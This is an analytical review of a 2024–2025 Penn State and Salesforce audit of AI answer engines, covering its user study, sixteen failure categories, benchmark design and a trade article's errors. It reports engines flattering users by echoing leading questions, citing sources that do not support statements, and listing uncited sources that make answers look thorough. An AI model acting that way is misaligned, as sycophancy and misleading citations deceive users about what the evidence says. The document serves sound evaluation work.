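# The Salesforce audit of AI answer engines: sixteen failures and how they were measured

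## What was audited, and when

An answer engine is a search tool that retrieves web pages and has a large language model write an answer from them, with citations back to the pages. In 2024, researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Salesforce AI Research, the business-software company's research arm, audited three popular answer engines, Perplexity, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and You.com. They first watched 21 experts use the engines and sorted the experts' complaints into 16 failures. Then they wrote software to score the engines on eight measures drawn from those complaints.

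The team published this work in three papers with mostly the same authors. A June 2026 trade article conflated the papers and got a good deal wrong. Anyone using the results therefore needs to know which engines the team tested, in which month, and which paper reports each result.

### From a question to a cited answer

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, describe an answer engine as a pipeline. One of the technical questions in their audit was "What are the most relevant models used in computational hydrology?", and an engine would handle it roughly like this:

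1. The user types the question into a search box.
2. The engine passes the question to a retrieval system, which can be an ordinary search engine, and gets back a handful of web pages that probably contain parts of an answer.
3. The engine puts the question and the retrieved pages into one prompt, with an instruction to answer on the basis of those pages.
4. The language model generates a long answer that a reader can follow without opening any of the pages.
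5. The engine inserts citations, usually small numbers, each linking a statement in the answer to a page that should support it.
6. The interface shows the answer beside a list of sources, and a click on a citation opens the page.

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. A traditional search engine stops after the second step and leaves the reading to the user. A deep research agent, a newer type of system that appears in this account from 2025, repeats the loop many times, using what it finds to plan further searches, before it produces a long report.

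Listed sources are often confused with citations. An engine can list five pages beside its answer but cite only two of them, and the other three still make the answer look well researched.

Answer engines use retrieval because a language model alone relies on its training data, which may be out of date. You.com gives an example on its current home page, *Search and inference for AI*. The company asked the same model a question about installing a Python database library, first without web search and then with it. Without search, the model recommended going back to an older version of Python, claiming that the library did not yet support the new one. With search, it answered that the library had supported the new version since October 2024. The example illustrates the purpose of retrieval, but You.com chose it to sell its search service, so it is not evidence of how often retrieval helps.

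Answer engines include citations because the third step only instructs the model to rely on the retrieved pages, and nothing forces it to. Venkit and colleagues point to earlier research in which attempts to hold models to the documents in a prompt had limited success, and to other work showing that models make things up even when given authoritative sources. A sentence in the finished answer may therefore come from a retrieved page or from the model's training, or it may be made up, and all of these look alike on the screen. With a citation, a reader who doubts a statement can open the page and see whether the claim is there.

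That only works if the citation points to a page that really supports the statement, and if somebody clicks. The audit looked into both.

But even an accurate citation shows only where a claim came from, not whether it is true. In May 2024, Google's AI search answers advised people to put glue on pizza because the system had treated sarcastic material from the web as serious. A reader who clicked an accurate citation would probably have recognized the joke, which is an argument for citations, but a benchmark that only checks whether the source supports the statement would have passed the answer. Sources that aren't joking can mislead models too. Venkit and colleagues cite ClashEval, a test in which models replaced their own correct knowledge with wrong information from a retrieved document more than 60% of the time.

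### Three papers, one user study

The October 2024 paper is a preprint, a manuscript posted publicly before or without formal review. It is the fullest of the three, with the user study, the 16 failures, 16 design recommendations, and the Answer Engine Evaluation (AEE), an automated benchmark of 303 questions and eight measures. The team ran every question through all three engines, which gave 909 answers to score, and released the code.

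Other people had tested such engines before. Venkit and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation of citations in generative search by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang. But they objected that researchers had built the existing benchmarks from a technical point of view, with little attention to the people who use the products. The new audit started instead with a user study and turned the participants' objections into measures that software could count. If the interviews missed something, the benchmark probably misses it too.

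In June 2025 the team presented a second version, *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), in Athens at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. It kept the user study, the failures and the recommendations but dropped the automated evaluation, and its subtitle now included "A Qualitative Understanding". Near the end, the paper lists "developing a usable evaluation benchmark" as future work.

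This is odd, because the preprint had released one eight months earlier. The FAccT paper gives no reason for the cut. Perhaps reviewers wanted a tighter paper, or the team had decided to publish the benchmark separately, as it then did. In the appendix, the caption to a diagram of the study still names the AEE framework as one of the study's products. The FAccT paper supports the interviews and the 16 failures but not any of the engines' scores, so a writer who quotes a score should not cite it as the source.

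The preprint dates its findings about the engines to August 2024, while the FAccT paper dates them to October 2024. The participants, the number who raised each complaint, and the tables of hovers and clicks are the same in both, so the later date does not appear to reflect a second round of sessions.

In September 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) renamed the benchmark and applied the same 303 questions and eight measures to nine systems, producing 2,727 answers. Four of the systems were web-search products: the three from the 2024 audit plus OpenAI's GPT-4.5/5. The other five were deep research agents or their nearest equivalents, from OpenAI, You.com, Perplexity, Microsoft and Google. The team ran no new user study and relied on the failures from the FAccT paper.

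| Paper | Lead author's affiliation | User study | Automated scores | Stated date of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues, preprint, October 2024 | Pennsylvania State University | Yes, 21 participants | Yes, 3 engines | August 2024 |
| Venkit and colleagues, FAccT, June 2025 | Pennsylvania State University | The same study | None | October 2024 |
| Venkit and colleagues, DeepTRACE, September 2025 | Salesforce AI Research | None of its own | Yes, 9 systems | 27 August 2025 |

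The lead author, Pranav Narayanan Venkit, published the user study under a university affiliation and had moved to Salesforce by the time of DeepTRACE. All four co-authors list Salesforce AI Research as their affiliation on the first two papers. By the third, Philippe Laban was at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's Copilot was one of the products tested. Copilot did badly on most of the measures, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

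The last date in the table may not apply to every result. Venkit and colleagues give 27 August 2025 for all the DeepTRACE results, but several averages for the older web-search engines are identical to those in the 2024 preprint. In both papers, Perplexity's answers average 18.8 statements and Bing Copilot's average 4.0 sources. Live products rarely change so little in a year, so the team most likely reused at least some of the old data. If so, those figures describe the engines of 2024.

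### The trade article of June 2026

Everything PR News' *Salesforce Answer Engine Audit*, an article for marketing executives with an edit date of 27 June 2026, brought new attention to the audit. It contains no new research. It correctly gives the venue and the numbers of participants and failures, and it points readers to the papers, but it misdescribes the failures and the measures.

Everything PR News lists seven items as being among the 16 failures and leaves the rest to the paper. Misattribution, which means citing a source that does not support the statement, is one of the 16, and reliance on very few sources roughly matches another. Cited links that lead nowhere, sponsored sources that look independent, and users taking the order of citations for a ranking are not among the 16. The list also includes people being unable to tell how recent a source is. The papers contain at most a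 loosely related complaint, from one participant who objected to an outdated page about Windows 10.

The list of measures is no better. The supposed eight include "URL validity" (whether a link works at all) and "answer completeness", but the benchmark scores neither. About 15% of the web addresses returned an error, because of a paywall or a missing page, and Venkit and colleagues left those sources out of every calculation that needed the page's text. They do recommend that engines reflect on how thorough an answer is, but the table that pairs recommendations with measures lists no measure for this. Another item, "confidence calibration", supposedly compares an engine's confidence with its accuracy. The actual measure only counts answers to debate questions (questions on a contested issue, worded to favour one side) that are both one-sided and as confident as the scale allows.

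Both lists omit one-sidedness itself, which 19 of the 21 participants complained about. This is probably the worst omission, since a reader who already agrees with an answer has no particular reason to notice that it is one-sided.

The Everything PR News article also misdescribes the study's design. The team split the participants into three groups of seven, and each group used one answer engine alongside Google, but the article says every participant tried all three engines. It also reports that users preferred whichever engine sounded more definite, regardless of how well its citations held up. The study could not have shown this, because no participant used more than one answer engine. The team recruited people for technical expertise, not for familiarity with answer engines as the article says, and about three in ten recruits did not know such engines beforehand.

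Everything PR News makes the remaining errors. It places all five authors at Salesforce and attributes the AEE benchmark to the FAccT paper, which had dropped it. It also describes DeepTRACE as covering agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The nine systems included none from Anthropic, and the description omits those from Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com.

This sloppy trade journalism matters because the outlet describes its work as "built to be cited by the AI engines that now answer the question". If one of those engines retrieved the article and told a user that dead links are among the 16 failures, the benchmark would not detect the false statement because the engine would have cited its source accurately.

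### The three products since 2024

Perplexity has changed the least in what kind of product it is. In December 2026, *How to get better answers from Perplexity* (Godwin, 2026) was still advising Engadget's readers on getting better-sourced answers from it. Search marketers now study it to learn how to appear in its citations. *How Perplexity Actually Picks Sources (I Read The Stream, Not The Answers)* (Mohanadasan, 2026) examines the raw data behind its answers to find which sites it cites for which kinds of question.

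Bing Copilot is harder to identify because the name could now refer to two products. The Copilot chatbot has required users to log in since August 2026, while the Copilot Search answers in Bing's results pages remained open to everyone (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Requiring Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers*). Microsoft then renamed the Bing answer box "AI Overviews", the name Google uses for its own. By November it was testing a return to the Copilot name. Schwartz (2026) found in *Bing Testing Renaming AI Overviews To Copilot Search Again* that both versions did the same thing. The participants in 2024 used a chat page on Bing's own site, so anyone repeating the audit would have to decide whether the chatbot or the search answers count as its successor.

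You.com has changed the most. Drecksler (2026), in *You.com co-founder and CTO Bryan McCann leaves to join Anthropic*, described the company's turn from consumer search to business customers. The *Search and inference for AI* page offers developers web search, cited answers and research as services to build into their own products. It is unclear whether the consumer chat that seven of the participants used is still available.

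You.com's co-founder and chief executive, Richard Socher, used to be chief scientist at Salesforce. You.com scored slightly higher than the other two engines in 2024. There is no sign that the connection influenced the result, and the scoring code is public.

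## Choosing the people and the questions

The audit's 303 test questions are based on about 30 hours of video calls with 21 people. The choice of those people and of what they typed limits what the engines' scores can show.

### The participants

Venkit and colleagues used email invitations, LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit to recruit 24 people who had a PhD or were working on one. They gave each a $60 gift card. Three took part in a pilot, which the team used to adjust the method and draft a codebook, the list of labels for sorting what people said. The other 21 took part in the main study.

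The 24 recruits were between 22 and 38 years old, with an average age of 29, and 16 were women. All three pilot participants were research scientists in artificial intelligence. The 21 people in the main study were 12 doctoral students, four postdoctoral researchers, three research scientists, a program manager and a medical practitioner.

Since each participant used only one engine besides Google, it matters how the fields fell across the three:

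| Field | Perplexity | Bing Copilot | You.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Education and social sciences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other (meteorology, transport, information science, public services) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Venkit and colleagues do not explain how they assigned people to engines. Half of the human-computer interaction researchers, who study interfaces, got Perplexity, and none of the AI researchers got You.com. With only seven people per engine, differences in complaints about two engines could easily come from differences in who used them.

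The case for using experts is that a layperson won't notice when a fluent, heavily cited technical answer is wrong. One participant asked Bing Copilot a question that combined three elements of a research problem. It produced an answer, but the participant knew that no published paper had yet combined all three. Someone outside the field would probably have accepted the answer.

The participants were young, however, and 16 of the 21 were doctoral students or postdocs, who are used to following up references. Even if all 21 objected to something, most users might not mind it or even notice. Their expertise also covered only half of the session, since a meteorologist, for example, has no special knowledge of the ethics of zoos. Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that both the engines and the recruitment were centred on the United States, so the results may not apply to other regions.

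The audit may also have found better citations than it would have with ordinary users, because experts ask expert questions. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical questions by Wu and others, in which models were much better at citing relevant references for questions from medical experts than for questions from the public.

### The sessions

The team held each 90-minute session one-on-one over Google Meet, then transcribed the recording. Participants began with a short questionnaire, in which they also listed three or four technical questions from their own field. These became the expertise questions.

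For the next 40 minutes, the participant tried each question in both the answer engine and Google, spending five to ten minutes per question. The researchers encouraged people to open links and asked them to think aloud, a standard method in usability research in which people say what they notice, like or distrust as they use a product. Thinking aloud shows when someone becomes suspicious, which a questionnaire afterwards would mostly miss. But someone who has to talk about an answer for several minutes will probably find more wrong with it than someone who glances at it between tasks.

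In the comparison with Google, participants seem to have used the answer engine first each time, in which case they already had one answer when they turned to Google. Google had also begun showing its own AI-written answers by then, and Venkit and colleagues do not mention whether participants saw any.

Participants spent the last 40 minutes on debate questions. They first rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with statements from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that presents arguments on both sides of contested issues. When a participant had an opinion, the researchers turned the statement into a "why" question. Someone who agreed that zoos should exist would get either the supportive question, "Why should zoos exist?", or the opposing one, "Why should zoos not exist?", and enter it into both the engine and Google. The researchers alternated between the two kinds, so each participant read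 some answers that matched their views and some that didn't.

This alternation was a good idea because it separates agreeing with the user from agreeing with the question. When a supporter of zoos types the opposing question, an engine that follows the wording argues against the user's own view. One participant complained about this, saying the engine would assume they held opinions they did not have.

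In the preprint, Venkit and colleagues also say they examined changes in participants' opinions. They give no results on this, and they left the sentence out of the FAccT version.

### From the sessions to 303 questions

Afterwards the team removed duplicates and close paraphrases by hand from the questions participants had asked, leaving 168 debate questions and 135 expertise questions.

These numbers are a little hard to reconcile with the sessions. Three or four technical questions each would give at most 96 from all 24 recruits. Venkit and colleagues also report an average of six per session, which comes much closer to 135, so people probably thought of more as they went along. The debate set is harder to explain, because to get 168 distinct questions from 21 people, each person would have to ask eight that nobody else asked, in 40 minutes that also included the opinion ratings and the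 Google searches. Perhaps the team included questions that it had prepared but nobody had time to run. That would do little harm, since the researchers wrote the debate questions anyway.

The mix of questions matters more. Debate questions make up 55% of the set, surely far more than their share of anyone's ordinary searches. Only two of the eight measures apply only to debate questions, and the team computes the other six over all 303 questions. So even an engine's citation accuracy depends mostly on how it answers debate questions like the one about zoos.

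The software also cannot judge whether answers are right, as the experts did, because the expertise questions come without correct answers. Venkit and colleagues acknowledge in the DeepTRACE paper that they do not evaluate correctness. The main reason for recruiting experts therefore applies to the interviews but not to the scores.

### Did the debate questions ask for one side?

A person who asks "Why should zoos exist?" is asking for reasons in favour of zoos. But the benchmark counts an answer as one-sided unless it contains statements on both sides, so an engine that gives only the reasons the user asked for will fail. The researchers knew that the questions favoured one side. Their instructions to the LLM judge, the language model that labels the answers, describe the question as "opinionated", and the DeepTRACE paper calls the debate questions "leading".

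Venkit and colleagues reply that the engines' sources covered both sides, but the answers left one out. One Perplexity user felt that the engine was conforming to the question, even though the pages it cited covered both the negatives and the positives. A Bing Copilot user opened a source that gave pros and cons and found that the answer had used only the arguments that fitted the question. The team recommends that engines give balanced answers, particularly to leading questions, to avoid reinforcing what the user already believes.

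This reply is only partly convincing. It relies on what participants noticed in particular answers, and nobody counted how often the listed sources contained opposing arguments. The software doesn't check this either, because it compares the sources only with statements in the answer. Besides, the librarian might photocopy only the chapter in favour of zoos from a balanced book. Whether that is a fault depends on what an answer engine should give someone who asks a leading question, which scoring can't settle.

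The objection fits some of the questions better than others. "Why should zoos exist?" is a request for arguments. But "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", also in the set, presupposes a disputed claim, and an answer that only lists reasons endorses it. Even the obliging librarian should point out that the claim is disputed.

Asking a neutral question such as "Should zoos exist?" alongside the two "why" questions would help to separate the two readings. If an engine gave both sides in reply to the neutral question but only one side in reply to each "why" question, it would be following the user's wording, and the one-sidedness scores would mostly reflect how the researchers phrased their questions. If it gave only one side in reply to the neutral question too, the wording would not explain the one-sidedness.

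Pairs of opposite questions cannot show whether an engine is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its user. In an appendix to the DeepTRACE paper, GPT-5 Deep Research answers "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?", and each answer mainly argues the side its question asked for. Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy, but an engine that simply answered each question as asked would produce the same pair of answers.

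The team could have added neutral versions with little extra work. Some participants seem to have asked neutral questions, such as "Should we be vegetarians?", but the papers mention these only because the engines defaulted to an American setting. Anyone who adds neutral versions now would have to change the judge's instructions, which have it sort statements by whether they agree with the question, because a statement can't agree or disagree with a neutral question like "Should zoos exist?". They would also need to run the test twice, once with live search and once with the same fixed set of pages for every wording. A search for "why should zoos exist" probably returns pages that favor zoos, so a one-sided answer could come from the retrieval step, the writing step or both.

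### Experiments on wording

People ask leading questions on their own, and AI search seems to encourage it. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) assigned each of 115 Americans one of three ProCon topics: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities, or student debt. Participants had to make at least three searches and then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search page, and others used a chat system built on GPT-4, with or without citations. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents.

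The researchers labelled every query and subtracted the share that went against the participant's prior opinion from the share that favoured it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for conventional search, 15 for the chat system and 16 for the chat system with citations. But the essays leaned towards the writers' prior opinions by about 35 points in all three groups. The chat system had instructions to stay neutral, so perhaps its balanced answers offset the slanted questions. If so, this supports the recommendation that engines present both sides when answering leading questions.

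A second experiment, with 223 people, supports it further. When Sharma and colleagues gave participants a chat system that shared their opinion, the slant in their queries was 43 points, compared with 16 with the neutral system. A system that argued against the participants made no significant difference to their queries. An engine that agrees with every leading question would behave similarly to the system that shared participants' opinions, so its users might ask more leading questions.

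But the same data are evidence against using only leading questions in a test set. In Sharma and colleagues' first experiment, an average of about 20% of queries favoured the participant's own view and 5% opposed it. The remaining three-quarters leaned neither way, and the audit's debate set largely omits such questions.

A newer study of medical questions holds the evidence fixed, which a proper test of the debate questions would also have to do. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in opposite ways, for example "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". Another model then judged which way the evidence pointed according to each answer. Answers agreed 72.0% of the time when the wordings were opposite and 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the positive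 version twice.

So the wording had a real but small effect, and most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway. The gap grew in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing one view. If wording turns out to matter much more in a live engine, retrieval may be one reason, because the wording also affects which pages the engine retrieves. The word "why" may be another. Yun and colleagues mostly asked whether or how well a treatment works, which leaves a model free to disagree, while the debate questions ask for reasons.

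*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), a health study from the year before, did include neutral wording. It compared questions whose wording fitted the truth, was neutral, or went against the truth. For every model and dataset, answers were most often correct when the wording fitted the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it went against the truth. A leading question can therefore pull a system's answer away from the one it would give to a neutral question. The result doesn't transfer directly to questions about zoos, where there is no agreed truth to score against, but an auditor could use the same three kinds of wording and count the arguments on each side.

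*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) already includes 2,000 questions of this kind on contested American political issues, generated with GPT-5.6 Sol and each labeled as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral in wording. Most take the form "What do you think about X?", which asks for the model's opinion. Anyone using them to audit an answer engine would need to reword them to ask for the arguments people make.

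## The sixteen failures the participants found

The sessions produced 21 transcripts of participants talking through search results. Venkit and colleagues sorted the complaints into 16 failures and counted how many participants raised each one.

### From transcripts to failures

The researchers used constructivist grounded theory, which builds categories from what people say instead of testing an existing hypothesis. "Constructivist" means they accept that their own outlook affects the categories.

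Researchers begin by coding the transcripts, which means attaching short labels to pieces of the text. According to *Application and challenges of using a Constructivist Grounded Theory methodology*, a discussion paper on clinical research, they first code word by word or line by line. This brings out details and keeps them open to several explanations. Line-by-line coding is slightly arbitrary because a line can end mid-sentence, so some researchers prefer to code the smallest passage that has its own meaning.

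The researchers each coded the transcripts line by line in Taguette, a program for labelling text. They grouped the labelled snippets into themes, then merged and refined the themes in discussion. For example, one Bing Copilot user noticed that an answer mentioned nutrients but the article it cited did not. Another thought a statement was true but couldn't find it in its source. A coder might label the first remark "nutrients not in article" and the second "true, but not in source", and the team would then put both under misattribution.

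Finally, the team sorted the failures by the part of the engine they concerned: the answer text, the citations, the sources or the interface. Each part has exactly four failures, a surprisingly even split for categories that came out of conversation. The team put two more findings in an appendix as minor ones. Twelve participants raised one of these, and three of the failures on the main list also have a count of 12, so the number of complaints can't have been the only reason for leaving it out. The total of 16 depends partly on how the team arranged the findings, and they may have wanted four for each part.

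According to Everything PR News, two analysts coded the transcripts independently, and others reviewed the coding and confirmed the failures. Venkit and colleagues say only that they coded individually and then talked, and they report no measure of how often they agreed.

That isn't necessarily a weakness. Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, argue that qualitative coding does not require agreement statistics and that reaching consensus by discussion often suits it better. This is convincing for the list of failures, because if one participant shows that an engine cited the wrong article, the problem exists even if coders would label it differently. It is less convincing for the counts, because coders have to judge whether someone who complains about a vague answer is complaining about missing detail. Another team might well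 have counted 17 people where this one counted 19.

### What the counts mean

| Part of the engine | Failure | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | A.I Too little detail | 21 of 21 |
| Answer text | A.II One-sided answers | 19 of 21 |
| Answer text | A.III Overconfident language | 16 of 21 |
| Answer text | A.IV Simplistic writing, little critical thinking | 14 of 21 |
| Citations | C.I Misattribution | 21 of 21 |
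| Citations | C.II Selective use of sources | 19 of 21 |
| Citations | C.III Missing citations | 18 of 21 |
| Citations | C.IV No explanation of why the engine chose its sources | 15 of 21 |
| Sources | S.I Too few sources | 19 of 21 |
| Sources | S.II Listed sources that the answer never cites | 13 of 21 |
| Sources | S.III Untrustworthy kinds of source | 12 of 20 |
| Sources | S.IV Different sources with the same content | 12 of 21 |
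| Interface | U.I No way to select or filter sources | 17 of 21 |
| Interface | U.II No human input, so the engine guesses the context | 17 of 21 |
| Interface | U.III Extra work to check answers | 14 of 21 |
| Interface | U.IV Unfamiliar citation format | 12 of 21 |
| Appendix | L.V Western context assumed | 12 of 21 |
| Appendix | U.V Forced answers where no information exists | 10 of 21 |

Each count is the number of participants who voiced a concern at least once, not an error rate. Suppose an engine made a noticeable citation mistake in one answer out of four, and each participant read ten answers. About 94% of participants would see at least one mistake, so the team could expect complaints from about 20 of the 21, even though three-quarters of the answers were fine. In the audit, every user of You.com and Bing Copilot complained of misattribution, but when the team scored the citations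 from these two engines, roughly two-thirds were accurate.

Low counts are just as hard to interpret, because the researchers asked participants to think aloud and the papers mention no checklist of failures. A participant who never brought up duplicate sources may not have seen any, or may have seen some and not thought them worth mentioning.

Nevedal and colleagues warn that adding numbers to qualitative results does not make them more rigorous and can mislead readers. They also note that qualitative studies describe a particular group in detail and do not aim to generalize statistically. So "90% of users find answer engines one-sided" would be a bad way to report 19 out of 21 participants. *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, a study of blind people's views on sharing research data, sensibly gives the number of participants behind a theme only to back up words like "many" or "a few",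 and avoids percentages because the sample was small.

The audit's counts show roughly how common each complaint was. Nearly everyone objected to one-sided answers and a little over half objected to duplicate sources, but the difference between 19 and 18 people isn't meaningful. Venkit and colleagues count distrust of sources out of 20 people and everything else out of 21. They don't explain why, and it could be a missing response or a typing error. The discrepancy matters little, because 12 people is a little over half of either total.

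The papers do not break the counts down by engine. But each engine had seven users, so any count of 15 or more must include users of all three. If 19 people raised a failure, they must have included at least five users each of You.com, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. For a count of 18 the minimum is four users per engine, and for 16 it is two. If the count is below 15, all the complaints could have come from the users of two engines.

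### The answer text

All 21 participants complained that the answers lacked detail, on both expertise and debate questions. The engines summarized so heavily that they left out much of the evidence for their claims. A You.com user wanted more data behind a claim. A Perplexity user pointed out that an answer made claims without any numbers, and thought an engine that cites sources should provide them.

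A generic sentence can mislead without being false. "This treatment improves recovery" could describe a large effect or a trivial one, and a reader who doesn't know the field can't tell which. The experts noticed that something was missing, and many went back to Google to find it.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a summary has to leave things out. An expert would probably find any summary of their own field thin, especially with the full pages one click away in Google. But longer answers would not have been enough. Perplexity wrote the longest answers in the automated test, and all seven of its users still complained. The benchmark does not measure missing detail, so this failure, one of only two that every participant raised, does not affect any engine's score.

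Nineteen participants objected to one-sided answers. One Perplexity user said the engine was "not arguing with you" but telling you that you were right and listing the reasons why. A You.com user wanted to read "the flip side of the argument" before fully trusting the answer.

The debate questions called for one side, so in a sense the engines followed the instructions, but their answers didn't look like advocacy. Readers of an essay called "The case for zoos" know that there is also a case against them. An answer that makes the same case in the tone of an encyclopedia looks like a summary of what people know about zoos, and the reader gets no hint that anything is missing.

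Venkit and colleagues print two answers side by side to illustrate the failure. Perplexity's answer argues only for the side in the question, while You.com's acknowledges several perspectives. But at least five of the seven participants who used You.com also complained about one-sidedness.

Sixteen participants found the engines' answers too confident, even on matters of opinion. One Perplexity user compared the tone to "God Voice", the style of articles that present themselves as the ultimate truth. Another felt convinced by an answer, then looked at the source, found it bad and began to doubt the answer. Readers can use confident wording to judge which claims to rely on, provided the confidence varies with the evidence. If an engine words every claim with equal confidence, the wording doesn't help readers judge, but it may still sway them.

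Venkit and colleagues say that all three engines wrote like this, but the three people they quote about it all used Perplexity. This is probably because Perplexity used the most confident language when the team measured it. But at least two users of each of the other engines raised the same concern.

The last failure in this group drew 14 complaints of more than one kind. An AI researcher using Bing Copilot called the answers "kind of childish" for a scientific question. One Perplexity user thought the text was fluffy and on the level of a fifth grader who hadn't consulted any sources, and another would have hesitated to give a student a pass for it. They objected to the style and to a lack of analysis, which don't always go together. Plain language is good in an answer for the general public, provided that the engine hasn't left out a disagreement among its sources to keep the answer simple.

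Some participants called the engines people pleasers, which the team also filed under simplistic writing. This complaint would fit better with one-sided answers. One Perplexity user felt that the engine was "only trying to validate me," which is a complaint about being agreed with rather than about vocabulary.

Participants wanted longer answers and also complained of fluff. An answer can have both problems if it consists mostly of introductions and generalities and leaves out the figures.

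### The citations

All 21 participants raised misattribution. In the simplest case, a true statement has the wrong citation. One Bing Copilot user accepted a statement as valid but could not tell where the engine got it, because the cited source did not contain it. The engine may have taken the statement from another page or from the model's training. A reader who wants to learn more about the statement cannot do so from the cited source.

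In another case, a You.com user found that the engine had found the right paper but cited parts of it that were irrelevant to the question. The team's summary table therefore calls the failure "misattribution and misinterpretation", which covers misusing the right source as well as linking to the wrong one.

Misattribution most easily misleads people who don't check citations. One Perplexity user asked whether the engine was using citations "to legitimize itself", but admitted to assuming that any citation was valid: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

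The same remark may help explain an inconsistency in the papers. Venkit and colleagues write that only a few users, those who examined the sources, saw through the illusion of credibility, but they also report that all 21 explicitly identified misattribution as a concern. Both can be true only if some participants voiced a general suspicion without ever catching a wrong citation themselves. If so, the 21 include people who only feared errors as well as people who saw them, which makes the count weaker evidence about the engines than it appears.

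Nineteen participants raised selective use of sources, which is harder to catch than misattribution because every citation can be accurate. For example, an engine might draw on a web page that lists four benefits and three harms of a diet, but report only the benefits, each with a correct citation. A reader who checks each statement against the page will find it supported, and will discover the harms only by reading the whole page.

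Several participants did read that far and were annoyed. A Bing Copilot user called the engine "manipulative" for taking only some of the information and showing one side. A You.com user felt that the engine had already picked out its information from the articles and was reinforcing "only certain notions".

Selective use overlaps with one-sided answers, and many of the remarks could go under either heading. In selective use, however, the engine had a page with both sides and dropped one while writing, so the search did not cause the failure. Participants also noticed selective use with expertise questions, which may not have two sides. An engine can leave out a technical article's caveats and limits as easily as it can leave out the arguments against zoos.

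The table that matches failures with recommendations and measures omits selective use. The one-sidedness measure will detect some of it in answers to debate questions, but nothing in the benchmark detects it in answers to expertise questions.

Missing citations bothered 18 participants. A Bing Copilot user wanted a reference for a claim that something was historical, but the engine gave none. Venkit and colleagues suspect that uncited sentences like this usually come from the model's training data rather than the retrieved pages. They add that the sentences may well be correct, but the user has no way to tell. Readers also tend to trust an uncited sentence more when it sits between two cited ones.

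The team again prints a comparison, in which Perplexity lists points without citations and Bing Copilot gives the source of each statement. The example fairly illustrates good citation, but it doesn't show how reliably Copilot provided it, since the complaint about the historical claim came from a Copilot user. There were 18 complaints about missing citations, so at least four users of every engine noticed the problem.

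One of the listed sources may support a statement that has no citation, but the user has to open them one by one to find it. A statement can also have three citations and no support in any of them. The participants complained about both problems, and an engine could fix either one without fixing the other.

One You.com user, identified only as P16, found missing citations annoying because they meant going to the website to compare notes, when it would have been simpler to start there. Almost the same words appear under another failure, the extra work of checking, but are attributed to P17, who used Bing Copilot. The team probably used one remark twice and got a participant number wrong, though two people may have said nearly the same thing. Filing a remark under two failures is normal in this kind of analysis, but it means the counts for the 16 failures are not independent evidence.

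Fifteen participants could not see why an engine had chosen its sources. One Perplexity user said it seemed to pick results from the first page of Google with no consistency. Another participant complained that it is easy to "cough out sources" without explaining which source each part of the answer came from. A short list of sources looks like a selection of the best ones, but the participants saw little sign that it was.

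### The sources

Nineteen participants wanted more sources than they got. The engines cited about three per answer on average, and some answers came almost entirely from one source. A Perplexity user who worked in climate science would have accepted a single source if it had been the right review paper, but the engine was citing "one weak article throughout". A You.com user said the answer just paraphrased one source. This is easy to miss when an answer has several paragraphs with a citation after each, because the reader may not notice that the citations all have the same number.

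In 13 cases, participants complained about listed sources that the answer never cited. Some called this "buffing", meaning that the extra sources made the engine look thorough. One Perplexity user found a listed article that seemed much more reliable than the ones the engine had used, and wondered why the engine hadn't used it.

This is the clearest difference between the engines. Perplexity listed five sources every time and cited an average of 2.6 of them. Bing Copilot listed an average of 4.5 and cited 2.8, while You.com listed 3.6 and cited them all. Only the 14 people who used Perplexity or Copilot could have met the problem, so the 13 complaints from the 21 participants represent nearly everyone who could have had one.

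One of the quotations does not seem to fit the failure it illustrates. Venkit and colleagues quote P12, who felt that the engine gave the impression of multiple sources but was really relying on one. According to the table of participants, however, P12 used You.com, the engine that did not have this problem. The table could be wrong, or the team may have filed the quotation under the wrong failure. P12 was complaining about a cited page that had only a blurb referring to another source, which is closer to duplicate content than to uncited sources.

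Twelve participants complained about duplicate content, where an engine cited two or more pages with the same text under different numbers. A Perplexity user found that the first two sources were the same content in different formats. A You.com user who discovered that an answer cited one website several times regretted not having checked the previous answer's citations too. Readers reasonably treat two sources as better than one because the second could have contradicted the first, but a duplicate provides no such check.

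The team illustrates this failure with a screenshot of a Perplexity answer that has eight sources, many of them duplicates. But the team also reports that Perplexity listed exactly five sources in every answer during the sessions, so the screenshot may come from some other occasion. It still shows that the failure occurred, but it probably doesn't show an answer that a participant saw.

Too few sources, uncited sources and duplicate sources are separate failures in the list, but their effects combine. If an engine lists five sources but cites only three, and two of those three are copies of the same text, the answer is based on only two distinct documents.

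The remaining failure in this group is about source quality. Twelve participants distrusted the kinds of sources the engines used, which included forums, blogs and opinion pieces as well as research articles. One Perplexity user got a LinkedIn post in reply to a scientific question and had no idea who had written it. The link was visible, but a claim from a LinkedIn post has the same kind of small numbered citation as a claim from a journal. People reading an answer also see the claim before the name of the site, the reverse of the order in ordinary search results.

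### The interface

Seventeen participants objected that they could not select or filter the sources. A You.com user doubted that the sources were legitimate but could not "choose or remove" any, and said that Google at least offered more to click on. A Perplexity user would have trusted themselves more than the engine to judge sources. This failure makes several of the others worse, because a user who notices that an answer depends on one weak article cannot exclude that article and have the question answered again.

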